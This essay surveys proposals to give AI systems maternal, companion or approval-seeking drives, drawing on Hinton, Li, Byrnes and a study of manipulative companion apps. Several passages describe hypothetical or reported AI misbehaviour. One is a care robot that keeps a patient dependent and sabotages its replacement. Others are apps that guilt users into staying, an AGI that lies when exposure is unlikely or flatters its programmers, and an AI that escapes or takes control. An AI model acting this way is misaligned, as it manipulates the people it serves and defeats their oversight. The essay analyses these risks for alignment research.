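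However, the power to leave can also make a frightened partner more possessive. Suppose Tom believes that Nadia might meet someone else if she goes out. Write q for the chance that he would lose her this way. Keeping her at home now has the added attraction of avoiding that loss, so the condition becomes

R − A + q × L > w × H + p × L.

If he puts q at 10%, the left-hand side rises from 4 to 14, and he tries to keep her at home after all. L increases with his attachment. Stronger attachment therefore restrains him when he thinks holding on is riskier than letting go, but makes him more possessive when he fears that letting go is riskier. Anxious attachment probably raises his estimate of q and makes the loss seem worse.

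Reassurance can lower that estimate for a while, but Tom learns more when Nadia goes out freely and comes back. If he always keeps her at home, he never sees evidence against his fear. Friends and relatives can help by objecting when he becomes controlling, as long as Nadia still sees them. Anyone proposing an attachment drive for an AI would have to ask whether the people it was attached to could leave it as freely.

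## Proposals to give AI a maternal or companion's attachment

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning pioneer of neural networks, doubts that people will be able to keep control of a superintelligent AI. In August 2025, at the Ai4 industry conference in Las Vegas, he proposed making such an AI care about people as a mother cares about her baby.

In *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Egan reports Hinton's view that any smart AI agent will quickly develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control. Technology companies hope to keep AI submissive, but Hinton expects it to be so much smarter than people that it could control us as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He attributes this to the mother's instincts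 and to social pressure on her to look after the baby.

Hinton also expects the instinct to last, because most of these AI mothers wouldn't want to lose it and let us die. In a later interview with Zhao (2025), he argued that it would last even in an AI that could rewrite its own code. He pointed out that most human mothers would never switch off their maternal instinct, though life might be easier without it.

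An AI that already cares would plausibly resist losing that care, since it would judge any change to its goals by the goals it has now. But it would also keep any mistakes in those goals, so an AI with a possessive kind of love would refuse to give up the possessiveness. An AI that learns continually could also drift away from its original desires without ever deciding to change them.

Hinton has not explained how to build such instincts. He told the conference that he wasn't sure how, but that researchers urgently needed to work on it. He has since repeated the idea without developing it much. TechCentral.ie (2026) mentions a Canadian radio appearance in February 2026 and quotes his view that we need "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", because people can fire an assistant but not their mother. When he returned to Ai4 in August 2026, he argued for a more conventional form of control,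 regulation. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that he compared developing AI to pressing the accelerator and regulation to the steering wheel.

### Whether people can be the babies

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and old friend of Hinton's, told Egan that a mother and her baby were the wrong way to frame the problem. She wants AI to preserve human dignity and agency, and thinks nobody should have to give up their dignity because a tool is powerful. She said in an earlier interview with Issues in Science and Technology, *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, that tools have no values apart from those of the people behind them. On this view, it makes little sense to ask a tool to love us, and the responsibility belongs to the people who build and govern it. Li told Zhao (2025) that humans must always stay in control.

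Hinton's proposal is for systems that pursue their own goals, so he and Li disagree about what future AI will be. When they shared a stage in 2026, he pointed to AIs that had escaped from sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test them. Li again called AI a tool. The escapes show that these systems can act in ways their makers didn't intend, but that can also happen with a badly made tool.

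Li's concern about dignity would still apply if AI stopped being a tool, because adults would live with a guardian they couldn't dismiss, even a perfectly loving one. Hinton accepts this. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said at the conference. That justifies accepting a parent only if there are no other options. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, suggested building collaborative relationships between people and AI instead. But if one partner is far more powerful, the collaboration lasts only as long as that partner wants it to, so Shear would still have to explain what makes the AI want it.

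The comparison also exaggerates how much a baby controls. A crying baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but she decides what it eats, where it lives and when it sees a doctor. The baby can influence her because she wants it to be well, but it can't get her to do things she considers bad for it. People who want a say in how an AI runs the world would need much more control than a baby has.

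Mothers are also partial to their own children and may care little about the child next door. If each AI had a mother's attachment to one person, the AIs might compete for money, medicine or safety on behalf of their own people. A single AI attached to everyone would avoid this, but a human mother raises only a few children, so the analogy gives little reason to expect an attachment to billions of people to work.

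Trivers showed that a mother's interests differ somewhat from her baby's even when she has only one child, though their shared genes limit the difference. Maternal care still sometimes fails, even though evolution had a very long time to shape it. An AI would have neither the shared genes nor that history. It might also lack the social pressure that Hinton mentions. Relatives and neighbors can shame a neglectful mother or take her child away, but a superintelligent AI would have nobody of comparable power to answer to, except perhaps other AIs.

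### Whether love needs its own drive

Byrnes thinks love needs no engineering principles beyond those of sympathy and approval, which suggests a possible mechanism for such attachment. He isn't enthusiastic about the word "love", though, and *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* allows that talk of AGIs needing to love humanity may be "just sentimental nonsense".

Hinton's description fits this view fairly well. A mother who suffers when her baby suffers has something like Sympathy Reward. Social pressure works on her because she cares what other people think of her, which is the effect Approval Reward would have. An engineer could therefore start with Byrnes's two drives, make the sympathy very strong and direct it at particular people.

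This leaves out the pain of separation. Sympathy gives an agent a reason to want someone to be happy, wherever that person is. An attachment drive also gives it a reason to want the person nearby. Byrnes may be right that engineers could write both in much the same kind of code, but the two drives reward different behavior. Leaving out the wish for closeness looks safer.

### How an AI could game a care reward

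Suppose Walter is recovering from a stroke at home, with a robot that has a mother's drives. He needs help with ten tasks a day, such as dressing and cooking, and the robot earns 1 point for each task it helps with. Within a month, it could teach him to do eight of the tasks himself. It earns 3,650 points in a year if it never teaches him, but only 970 if it does (300 in the first month and 670 in the rest of the year).

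The robot can keep Walter dependent without injuring him by doing up his buttons before he tries, and he will probably be grateful for the help.

Rewarding results instead of acts of care removes this incentive, as it did in Yoshida and Man's simulations. A robot whose reward depended on Walter's wellbeing would have a reason to teach him. But a mother's attachment also makes closeness rewarding. Write W for Walter's wellbeing on a ten-point scale, T for the hours he spends with the robot each day, and k for the value of an hour together. The robot's daily reward is then

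r = W + k × T.

Suppose W is 6 and T is 10 if Walter stays dependent, while W is 8 and T is 2 if he recovers his independence. The robot does better by keeping him dependent when

6 + 10k > 8 + 2k,

which is true whenever k is more than 0.25. At k = 0.5, for example, it earns 11 points a day from a dependent Walter and 9 from an independent one. It cares about his wellbeing in both cases, but it gives up some of that wellbeing for his company.

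The robot also has a reason to prevent separation. Walter might want to move in with his daughter, or replace the robot with a newer model. If the robot had learned to want his wellbeing for its own sake, it might accept a better replacement, as a dying parent arranges a guardian for a child. But the pain of separation would push it to resist. It could warn him that the new model was unreliable, or develop a fault that only he knew how to fix.

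Hinton proposed maternal care because he feared that AI would try to stay alive and gain control. But caring for someone also gives an AI reasons to do both, because it can't look after them if it is switched off and can protect them better if it has more control. The proposal therefore depends on the AI using its control kindly. In human couples, the power to leave helps keep possessiveness in check, and people would lose that check with a maternal AI they couldn't dismiss.

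A robot attached to Walter would compete with his daughter for his time, because he might spend time with it when he isn't with her. Bonded voles attack strangers, but the robot could discourage him from seeing her in less obvious ways, such as passing on her messages when he is tired or reminding him of an old quarrel. She is also the person most likely to notice that he could dress himself if the robot let him.

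Finally, the robot may override Walter's wishes in order to keep him safe. Suppose he wants to go sailing. The trip is worth 5 to him, and he faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of drowning, which he counts as a loss of 2,000. His expected loss is 2, so he wants to go. The robot gives his gain and his loss exactly the weight he does, but it would also lose him. If it counts that as a further loss of L, it stops him when

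2 + L / 1,000 > 5,

or whenever L is more than 3,000. A more attached robot would forbid more of the things he enjoys, even though it understood perfectly well how much he enjoyed them.

This problem is easy to miss in the example of a baby. People approve when a mother pulls a toddler away from the water, because a toddler can't weigh the risk. Walter can weigh it, so Li's objection about agency is strongest in cases like his.

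Good parents also enjoy seeing a child manage alone, and designers could reward the robot for Walter's independence. The robot might then withdraw its help too early, or count him as independent once he had given up asking for it. Human parents make these mistakes too, but their children eventually become as strong as they are and can decide when to leave.

### How people could exploit the AI's care

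A baby's cry gives it power over its mother, and adults can use displays of distress the same way. If an AI responds strongly to need, people can get more from it by seeming needier than they are. A student could claim to be having a breakdown so that the AI will write an essay. A criminal could claim that a gang will kill his family unless the AI helps him break into a bank's computers. The "pity play" that Byrnes associates with sociopaths would be especially useful against an AI that couldn't bear to see the people it cares for suffer.

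Some of this would be unintentional. If Walter gets the robot's full attention on bad days and little on good ones, he may come to dwell on his symptoms. Time with him may also reward the robot, which would give both of them a reason to prolong his illness.

The AI could protect itself by discounting displays of need, as parents do, but stoical people would then get too little help. An AI that served millions might also end up giving most of its attention to the most persuasive complainers.

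Hinton could reply that a superintelligent mother would see through faked distress. If she did, she would act on her own estimate of what people needed, whatever they said, which would make her harder to exploit but also much harder to control. Anyone who fakes distress well can steer an AI that responds to displays of distress. But if the AI responds only to need it has verified, people who disagree with its judgment lose the only means of control that a baby has over its mother.

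### Ani and the companion apps

No company is known to have built an AI with a mother's attachment, but several sell AIs that act attached to the user as a partner or friend would. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added an animated girlfriend called Ani to its chatbot, Grok. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation, reportedly defined Ani's personality. An unofficial copy, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, describes Ani as "EXTREMELY JEALOUS", possessive and in a codependent relationship with the user. According to this copy, Ani should expect the user's undivided adoration and shout expletives when jealous.

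xAI has not confirmed this copy. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* did find that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for its characters, including Ani's, and MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* also attributes the word "codependent" to xAI's instructions. If the copy is genuine, Ani's jealousy was a part that somebody wrote for it. The same prompt tells the character to chat as though it had just met the user and to behave as a girlfriend who is madly in love. A learned attachment would have had to develop between those two stages.

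The product seems to work on the user's drives. Euronews (2025) reports, from Grok's own description, that Ani has an "affection system" in which the user's choices in conversation can affect whether it blushes or sends a heart. The user gets small doses of approval, and the company benefits from the user's attention. In a column that TechCentral republished in 2025, Parmy Olson noted that xAI was spending $1 billion a month and expected sales of $500 million that year. She described how Chai, another companion app, lets developers earn digital coins for designing bots that keep users hooked. A business that earns more when people stay longer has its own version of k, even if its software has no drives.

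*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion. The researchers then sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", picked at random from a prepared list. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers independently judged whether each reply was manipulative.

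In five of the six companion apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer, and about 13% of the manipulative replies described it as physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies in 200. One app is a small comparison group, but it shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them.

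The researchers sent these prepared goodbyes after very short conversations with a simulated user, so the audit doesn't measure how often real users meet such replies. People said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of real conversations in three other datasets, and more often in longer ones. The people who give an app the chance to send such a reply therefore tend to be its heaviest users.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered each person with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit, and the person could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table gives the averages.

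| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral farewell** | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| **"You're leaving already?"** | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| **"Please don't leave, I need you!"** | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| **Complaint at not getting an answer** | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| **Grabbing the user's arm** | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| **"I want to say one more thing"** | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |

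Every manipulative reply kept people longer, but by no more than about a minute and a half on average. The hint of something left unsaid made people curious, and the other replies provoked anger that led some to answer back, but enjoyment did not keep them there. In 250 conversations that continued, about three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

The apps' behavior is a product of how companies wrote or trained their software, though De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether it comes from developers' prompts, from fine-tuning or from optimizing the models. Nothing in the study suggests that an app found a user's departure painful and learned to prevent it. Ani's scripted jealousy is also not evidence of whether a real attachment drive would make an AGI jealous. The experiments do show that people can find it hard to leave an app that sends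 messages urging them to stay, even after using it for only 15 minutes.

These findings also suggest which tactics such an AGI would learn. Pleading and grabbing held people for a while but made them more inclined to quit. The unfinished remark held them longest, without that effect. An AGI that wanted to keep someone for years would therefore do better to be interesting whenever the person was about to leave than to act like Ani. The person and the AGI's designers might both fail to recognize this as possessiveness.

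## Giving an AGI human-like approval and sympathy drives: Byrnes's analysis of 2026

Byrnes's design includes drives for sympathy and approval but not attachment. In people, the risk of getting caught and the wish to think well of oneself both help keep these drives in check. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* is the fullest attempt so far to determine whether such checks would still work in a machine.

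Byrnes imagines a grim scenario in which a research group has built a brain-like AGI that pursues its reward ruthlessly, and the programmers ask him what reward function they should write instead. Other groups are at most a year or two behind, the AGI needs far less computing power than most people expect, and the campaign to pause AI development has failed. Many people would dispute some of this, but most of his argument about the drives depends only on the assumption that the AGI will eventually be much more powerful than the people it is supposed to care about.

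### Why sympathy alone leads to forced bliss

As a first approximation, Byrnes expects Sympathy Reward to make an AGI want people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure. This desire is consequentialist, meaning it is about how the world turns out, so any method that works will satisfy it. A powerful AGI could strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, or kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

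A person who objected to the drip would still feel more pleasure on it, so the objection would hardly count. Like Hinton's AI mothers, the AGI would have a reason to take control. Very different goals tend to lead to the same intermediate aims, which AI researchers call "instrumental convergence." Byrnes doesn't think universal bliss is the worst possible future, but he wants people to be able to go on living ordinary lives if they choose, and he thinks the vast majority would agree.

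The AGI also has to care about the right beings. It may treat humans as most people treat bacteria if it doesn't recognize that they have feelings, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears if it sees feelings everywhere. Byrnes suggests using ordinary machine learning to detect human faces and speech, and tuning the drive to respond to people rather than animals. He expects animals to do well anyway, to the extent that people want them to. One commenter pointed out that concern might also fade with distance, so an AGI that cared intensely about its own country and only faintly about others could be dangerous even if it counted everyone as human.

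### Pride and the imagined audience

Byrnes thinks Approval Reward discourages people from forcing bliss on others. Most of us would be ashamed to drug a friend against his will, however much he might enjoy it. The drive makes people proud of following social norms and respecting what others want, and this pride can influence them even when nobody is watching.

It comes from the habit of imagining an admirer's reaction, which gives a weak but immediate reward. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if a typical person did this 10,000 times a day, often without noticing.

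Over the years, this habit shapes what people think they really want. Byrnes imagines someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire outdoor life, she will probably think of the walk as her true desire and the book as a bad habit. With bookish friends, she would probably think the reverse. Thinking about herself tends to remind her how others see her, so wanting what they admire feels good.

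Rewarding an AI for good behavior would not be enough to produce this kind of pride. Suppose someone secretly presses a reward button whenever they see a robot follow a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want to be seen following rules, which gives it no reason to follow them when no one is watching.

In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes explains how pride could stop an agent from manipulating the person whose approval it wants. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and wants his praise. Alex is sure he could trick Hugh into thinking him honest, which would please the real Hugh later. But while Alex is considering the trick, he imagines a Hugh who knows the whole plan and is appalled. The plan therefore feels bad to Alex, and he will drop it unless something outweighs that feeling.

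This resembles Hibbard's idea of having present-day Maria judge what an AI plans to do to her, but Byrnes takes his version from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who proposed "approval-directed agents" that would do only what their supervisors would want them to do. Byrnes doesn't think Christiano's methods for building them, known as iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), would work very well. But he sees human pride as evidence that a generally intelligent mind can be motivated this way.

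Abram Demski, another researcher, had identified two difficulties with such agents. No person could inspect every plan an AGI considers, so the AGI would need a learned stand-in for its supervisor, and the stand-in's judgments might differ from the real person's. The stand-in would also be limited to the supervisor's knowledge, so it couldn't evaluate a plan in a field the supervisor didn't understand.

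Pride may partly avoid the problem of limited knowledge. Byrnes notes that a string theorist could be guided by how he imagines Jesus would see his conduct, though Jesus never evaluated string theory. An imagined audience like this can condemn hiding a failed experiment, but it can't tell whether a reactor design is safe.

Imagined approval can still be an inaccurate stand-in for what is actually good. A commenter objected that nothing corrects it if the two diverge. Byrnes replied that he had no alignment plan. He studies pride to understand how such motives work, much as the Wright brothers learned from soaring birds without building a plane that looked like a bird.

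### Approval now or approval later

Byrnes's central worry is an AGI that wants approval from real people. Suppose its programmers ask it for a plan to make a superintelligent AI safe. If it wants them to be pleased in the short term, it will write the plan they will find most convincing, which may be wrong. Byrnes takes the constant disagreement among AI safety specialists about such plans as abundant evidence that people can believe in ones that wouldn't work. The programmers might not discover the AGI's sycophancy until they had acted on its plan.

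Byrnes thinks it would be worse to try to fix this by making the AGI want people to be pleased in the long run, when they can judge the results. Even a plan that works may eventually disappoint people, since they can be ungrateful or change their minds, so the surest way for a powerful AGI to secure their eventual approval is to take over the world and brainwash them.

Byrnes expects an AGI that takes pride in being helpful to be sycophantic too, because people don't usually find it kind or helpful when someone refuses to "agree to disagree" and keeps arguing. So an AGI that modeled itself on the common idea of a helpful assistant would drop an important objection too soon.

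Byrnes debates this in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The optimist says a sycophantic AGI could still be useful for tasks whose results people can check. The pessimist answers that no such task would protect the world from the next group's dangerous AI. The pessimist's answer depends heavily on Byrnes's scenario. If people had more time, or if other measures could stop the next group, an AGI that did only checkable work would be much more valuable than the pessimist thinks.

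### Whether honesty depends on getting caught

Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether pride would survive in an AGI far more powerful than people. He also presents this question as a dialogue.

The pessimist begins with the theory that people mostly act to increase their future prestige, which he thinks is wrong in its details but contains a good deal of truth. A superintelligent AI with that motive would turn humans into adoring fans, then modify their brains to feel more adulation than any human ever has.

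The pessimist then uses Byrnes's own honesty as an example. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. Byrnes can imagine this only because getting caught seems at least slightly plausible. A sufficiently powerful AI could find lies so unlikely to be discovered that the idea of getting caught would make no sense to it. The pessimist concludes that a drive for approval can make people of similar power cooperate, since they can catch and shame one another, but that it won't make a superintelligent AI nice to humans.

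A formula helps to locate the disagreement. Let G be what an agent would gain from a lie, p the chance of getting caught, and S the shame of exposure. Let I be the immediate discomfort of seeing itself as a liar. The agent lies if

G > p × S + I.

Suppose G is 5 and S is 100. Someone with a 10% chance of getting caught expects shame of 10, which is more than G, so he tells the truth even if I is zero. If an AGI puts its chance of getting caught at 1 in 100,000, its expected shame is only 0.001, so its honesty depends almost entirely on I.

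The optimist thinks that I can be large even when p is tiny. People care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character into liking them. The pessimist jokingly points out that some people write fan fiction in which their hero compliments them. The optimist dismisses this as very uncommon. But anyone who imagines an audience can also imagine a more lenient one, much like the AGI that talks itself out of noticing distress.

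The pessimist then argues that pride may restrain someone for a while, but needs occasional support from real approval and real exposure. People without social contact can start behaving badly or irrationally, and so can people with unchecked power over others. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, remained fairly sane and humble. But he is only one leader, and his power was never absolute. The optimist also suggests that if human pride needs such support, programmers might find the mechanism responsible and adjust it so that an AGI's pride doesn't.

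The optimist's best argument comes from Byrnes's closer look at his own feelings. He worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. But he hardly minds disagreeing with someone in public, even if they will think less of him, as long as he is confident he is right. He concludes that he is mainly protecting his image of himself as honest and correct.

A commenter suggested that this confidence may include expecting others to agree eventually. If so, Byrnes is still counting on future approval. This is hard to settle by introspection, and Byrnes says he is more neurotic than most people and may not be typical.

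Byrnes draws a useful distinction between fearing exposure and being nice. A ruthless AGI that was only afraid of getting caught would wait to act until it had a very good plan. He ends up believing that some virtuous motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way.

### Whether the desire for outcomes wears down virtues

Even if the AGI's pride is real, it will also have the consequentialist desires that come from sympathy, and Byrnes's pessimist fears that these will eventually outweigh its pride. An AGI that wants universal bliss and also wants to respect social norms could gradually change the norms, with each step acceptable by the standards of its time. AI safety researchers call a related problem the "nearest unblocked strategy": if designers forbid one route to a goal, the agent finds the closest route they didn't forbid.

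Suppose people find it acceptable to spend one hour a week in a machine that produces artificial bliss. Each year, the AGI encourages them to spend 10% more time there, and they get used to it. Nobody would object much to the first increase, which is only six minutes a week. But at 10% a year, they would spend all 168 hours of the week in the machine after about 54 years, without the AGI ever forcing anyone or breaking a norm of the day.

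The optimist replies that this assumes a shortsighted conscience. An AGI that could plan 54 years ahead could also recognize that it was manipulating a whole culture, and its pride would discourage it from doing so. The pessimist answers that the drift need not be deliberate, since human culture has changed greatly with hardly any forethought. The optimist thinks this happened because nobody is in charge of human culture, whereas a single dominant AI could look ahead.

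The pessimist then objects that virtues concerned with present conduct may not stop a slow change, while virtues concerned with the distant future look like the consequentialist goals they were supposed to restrain. The optimist suggests that an agent could judge its whole life as a story, and could be proud of one that included both cooperating today and helping to bring about a good future. The pessimist replies that these aims will sometimes conflict, and that nothing guarantees the agent will then give the distant future enough weight.

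The optimist finally proposes an intermediate strength for the drives as a compromise. Overwhelming Sympathy Reward would lead to forced bliss and extremely weak Sympathy Reward would have no effect, so some strengths in between should let sympathy have an important effect without overpowering everything else. The pessimist accepts this as plausible, but neither knows the right setting.

Finding a setting that works at every scale may be harder. Let w be the weight the AGI gives to other people's pleasure, b the extra pleasure each person would get from forced bliss, and n the number of people. Let P be how ashamed the AGI would be of forcing them. If its sympathy simply adds up across people, it forces bliss on them when

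w × b × n > P.

With w = 0.01, b = 10 and P = 50, the AGI would leave a village of 400 alone but force bliss on a town of 600. It could therefore pass every test on small groups and fail once it had power over many people. The danger would be smaller if its shame also grew with the number of victims. Humans may have some accidental protection against this failure because their sympathy doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people involved, as the "collapse of compassion" suggests.

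The optimist also points out that ordinary people don't force others into pleasure machines. The pessimist doubts that this will remain true of humanity in the long run. Byrnes concludes that the problem is solvable in principle, contrary to his pessimist's claim, but that an AGI could still fail this way in practice.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI could also be restrained by virtues or rules quite unlike ours, as long as they produce safe behavior whenever the AI actually has a chance to go rogue. But it acknowledges that this doesn't remove the worry that an AI with long-term goals might turn to the nearest unblocked strategy.

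### Two routes to pride

Much depends on what an AGI is proud of, so Byrnes asks how people come to be proud of one thing rather than another. He imagines a man called Bob who becomes a proud wine connoisseur.

In what Byrnes calls the "person-first" route, Bob starts with people he admires, either friends or favorite celebrities, who think knowing about wine is wonderful. They are pleased when he talks about it, and he enjoys imagining their approval when they aren't there. In the "desire-first" route, Bob starts by loving the taste of wine. The two routes can combine, and Byrnes sees them as ends of a spectrum.

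It is less obvious how a taste for wine turns into pride. Byrnes suggests that when Bob sees someone talk excitedly about wine, his excitement becomes a kind of admiration for that person. Approval Reward then makes him want to be someone such a person would admire.

Bob's own enthusiasm may also affect how he perceives other people's feelings. Byrnes describes an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him beat the boss in a video game. The adult says before and after watching that he doesn't care, but the boy beams and thanks him. Byrnes once thought that people like this boy mistakenly believe others share their interests. A smart AGI would soon correct such a mistake and might then lose the pleasure of sharing. Byrnes now leans toward a different explanation, in which one thought spills over into another without any false belief. This effect would be more likely to last in an intelligent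 AGI. He is still quite uncertain about this explanation and considers the question very important.

The person-first route seems easier to engineer, because programmers could choose whom the AGI admires by using software that recognizes particular people on video, whereas parents can't stop their teenagers from admiring terrible role models. But programmers would have much less control over what the AGI learned to do for the chosen people's approval.

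Suppose an AGI admires a person named Hugh, who approves of 100 of its answers. It was honest in 80 of them and only seemed honest in the other 20. Hugh's approval is the reward, so seeming honest was rewarded all 100 times and being honest only 80. Seeming honest is also easier to learn, because an AGI trying to predict Hugh's reaction will notice how it comes across to him. Byrnes therefore expects the AGI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, and to become willing to "lie, cheat, and steal" for approval.

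Programmers could try to lock in an AGI's motives early, while it still earned approval by honest means. Young children seem to go through such a period, but Byrnes doubts that an AGI would.

Byrnes prefers the desire-first route, starting with an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. These feelings wouldn't make the AGI safe by themselves, because any agent with goals has a reason to avoid confusion. But they might lead it to admire people who explain things clearly and honestly, and then to take pride in doing the same. He explains his own scruples about honesty this way. He wonders whether he likes the idea because the AGI would resemble him, and decides that the appeal is probably more familiarity than narcissism.

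Love of understanding doesn't always lead to honesty. A scientist can be fascinated by the truth and still hide a result that would embarrass her. Byrnes would therefore keep some desire for approval from real people. The AGI needs real people to share its insights with, and although caring about their approval can encourage sycophancy, it can also encourage respect for democratic fairness.

### The truth-seeking adviser

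Byrnes calls his favorite design a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would have read-only access to every book and website, and would try to work out how to get safely through the arrival of superintelligent AI. It would then discuss the options with people, who would decide what to do. He expects the plan to fail, but every other plan he can think of seems even worse.

It is appealing partly because many people might accept it. Someone who thinks the danger of human extinction is nonsense might still ask such an AGI how AI will change the world. Mistakes in the AGI's values would also matter somewhat less than in an AGI that took charge, because it would give advice instead of acting alone.

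Byrnes lists many ways this could go wrong. The AGI might be mistaken, since truth-loving nerds disagree about a lot. It might also be right but unable to persuade anyone, though it could first build credibility by making good forecasts or solving mathematical problems. Superhuman persuasion could also help, but an AGI that persuasive can probably convince people of lies too.

The AGI would also have to care about the future to the right degree. If it cared too little, it would do a poor job of finding what mattered. If it cared too much, it might escape and deal with the danger on its own. Byrnes tentatively thinks a workable middle level exists because some people seem to have it. But those people have never had the option of taking over the world, so their restraint is weak evidence about how an AGI with that option would behave.

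### The dilemma over updating

To give an AGI social drives, programmers must connect its reward function to what it has learned about people. They could let it watch many videos of people, then search its world model for concepts such as joy or embarrassment and label them. Videos could support Sympathy Reward, but Approval Reward would also need live people who react to the AGI, for example by saying "great!" when it solves a problem they gave it.

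These labels produce what Byrnes calls "visceral reactions", which make some thoughts feel good and others feel bad. He doesn't know whether programmers should ever stop updating these reactions with new labels.

Suppose a team labels an AGI's statements as honest or dishonest. While the AGI talks about familiar things, the labels are mostly right. Then it starts inventing technology that the team doesn't understand, and the team labels a persuasive but misleading report as honest. If the team keeps training the AGI on its labels, the AGI learns to feel good about misleading reports of that kind. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once someone tries hard to score well on it.

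If the team stops updating, the AGI keeps the reactions it had when the labels were good, but its concepts change as it continues to learn. Suppose it learned to feel uneasy about saying false sentences, and years later it mostly communicates through interactive simulations. A simulation can mislead people without containing any false sentences, so the AGI may never feel that unease. Byrnes thinks severe changes of this kind could happen even without new technology, just from thinking hard about philosophy.

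The pessimist's claim that honesty depends on lies occasionally being exposed raises the same dilemma. Updating an AGI's sense of shame on people's real reactions keeps it tied to what they object to. But once the AGI is powerful enough to control those reactions, it can learn the wrong lesson from them. If the updates stop, its sense of shame may no longer apply to the ways it is able to deceive.

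Byrnes describes a similar dilemma about values such as the belief that torture is bad. If no values are locked in, nobody can predict what an AGI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. Locking some in would prevent moral growth and might leave the AGI with values that no longer make sense in a changed world.

For months, Byrnes kept rejecting plans, some because updating would corrupt the AGI's values and others because those values would become outdated. He came to think that humanity would face both problems even if nobody could build AGI. If he has to choose, he mostly favors continued updating over locking values in, because human society already works that way. The truth-seeking adviser could postpone some of the trouble by thinking about new technologies before anyone uses them. Byrnes also hopes that an AGI could foresee changes in its values and protect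 the values it cares about, though it would also protect any bad ones.

A commenter proposed a compromise in which the AGI predicts where a series of changes to itself would lead. It could refuse a change that would end in torture and otherwise defer to human feedback. The AGI would still need a reasonably good starting point and accurate predictions.

### Objections and uncertainty

One commenter argued that Byrnes was worrying about the wrong kind of agent. He cited *Risk-Averse AIs*, a report by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. He proposed making an AI strongly prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on ruling the world, so that it would cooperate for modest pay whatever else it wanted.

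Byrnes's reply in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* is again about sycophancy. He imagines asking an AI with these drives how to stop another company's dangerous AI. It can rebel, with a 50% chance of success. It can give flattering advice that people will accept and pay for, but the advice won't work and the other AI will later destroy everything. Or it can give honest advice, which people may reject, in which case it goes unpaid and the disaster still happens.

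As an invented example, suppose the AI values ruling the world at 1, getting paid and surviving at 0.95, getting paid before the disaster at 0.6, and disaster without pay at 0. Rebellion is then worth 0.5 on average. Honest advice is worth 0.57 if people accept it 60% of the time. Flattering advice is worth 0.6, so the AI flatters. The caution that keeps it from rebelling also makes it prefer the certain payment for bad advice.

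The commenter conceded that Byrnes had found a flaw, but thought people could avoid it by letting the AI carry out its plans without having to persuade them. Byrnes answered that an AI with that much freedom could simply take what it wanted, and the two didn't reach agreement.

Other objections concern the human model. One reader suspected that friendly and hostile drives develop from the same processes, so that an AGI might resist attempts to separate them as it became more capable. Another asked whether disagreeable nerds are seeking truth or unconsciously choosing questions that will win them status. If they are seeking status, an AGI with the same motives would bring back the problem of approval. Byrnes rejects the idea that evolution could have built in a goal as abstract as status, and he points out that people sometimes stand up for principles when they expect everyone to scorn them.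 Such people may be uncommon, but a few are enough to show that a brain can work that way.

A harder objection to answer is that some people are safe partly because they are limited. A decent person can't outthink everyone else or rewrite their own brain. If an AGI were safe only because its designers had limited its intelligence, someone else could copy the design and remove the limit. Byrnes agrees that the human example needs many caveats, but he still thinks it shows that some minds can make the world better. He also notes that an AGI would not have to resemble the average person.

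Byrnes is also uneasy about how convoluted his own proposal is. It relies on labeled emotions, imagined audiences, a dislike of confusion and a poorly understood spillover between thoughts to make an AGI tell the truth. The pessimist in his analysis finds it terrifying to expect this arrangement to survive new technology and self-modification, while the optimist hopes it is one case of a simpler principle that nobody has found yet.

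Nobody has tested any of this in an AGI, and the post reports no experiments on simpler agents. Byrnes says his ideas need much more scrutiny and are very far from a complete plan, which would need a list of assumptions and a way to test each one. He next wants to study why some adults care about the truth while others tell people what they want to hear. He believes differences in the strength of innate drives explain much of this, and that the large literature on personality could help him work out how. A commenter warned that little of that research connects personality to genes or brain circuits, so he might have to start almost from scratch.
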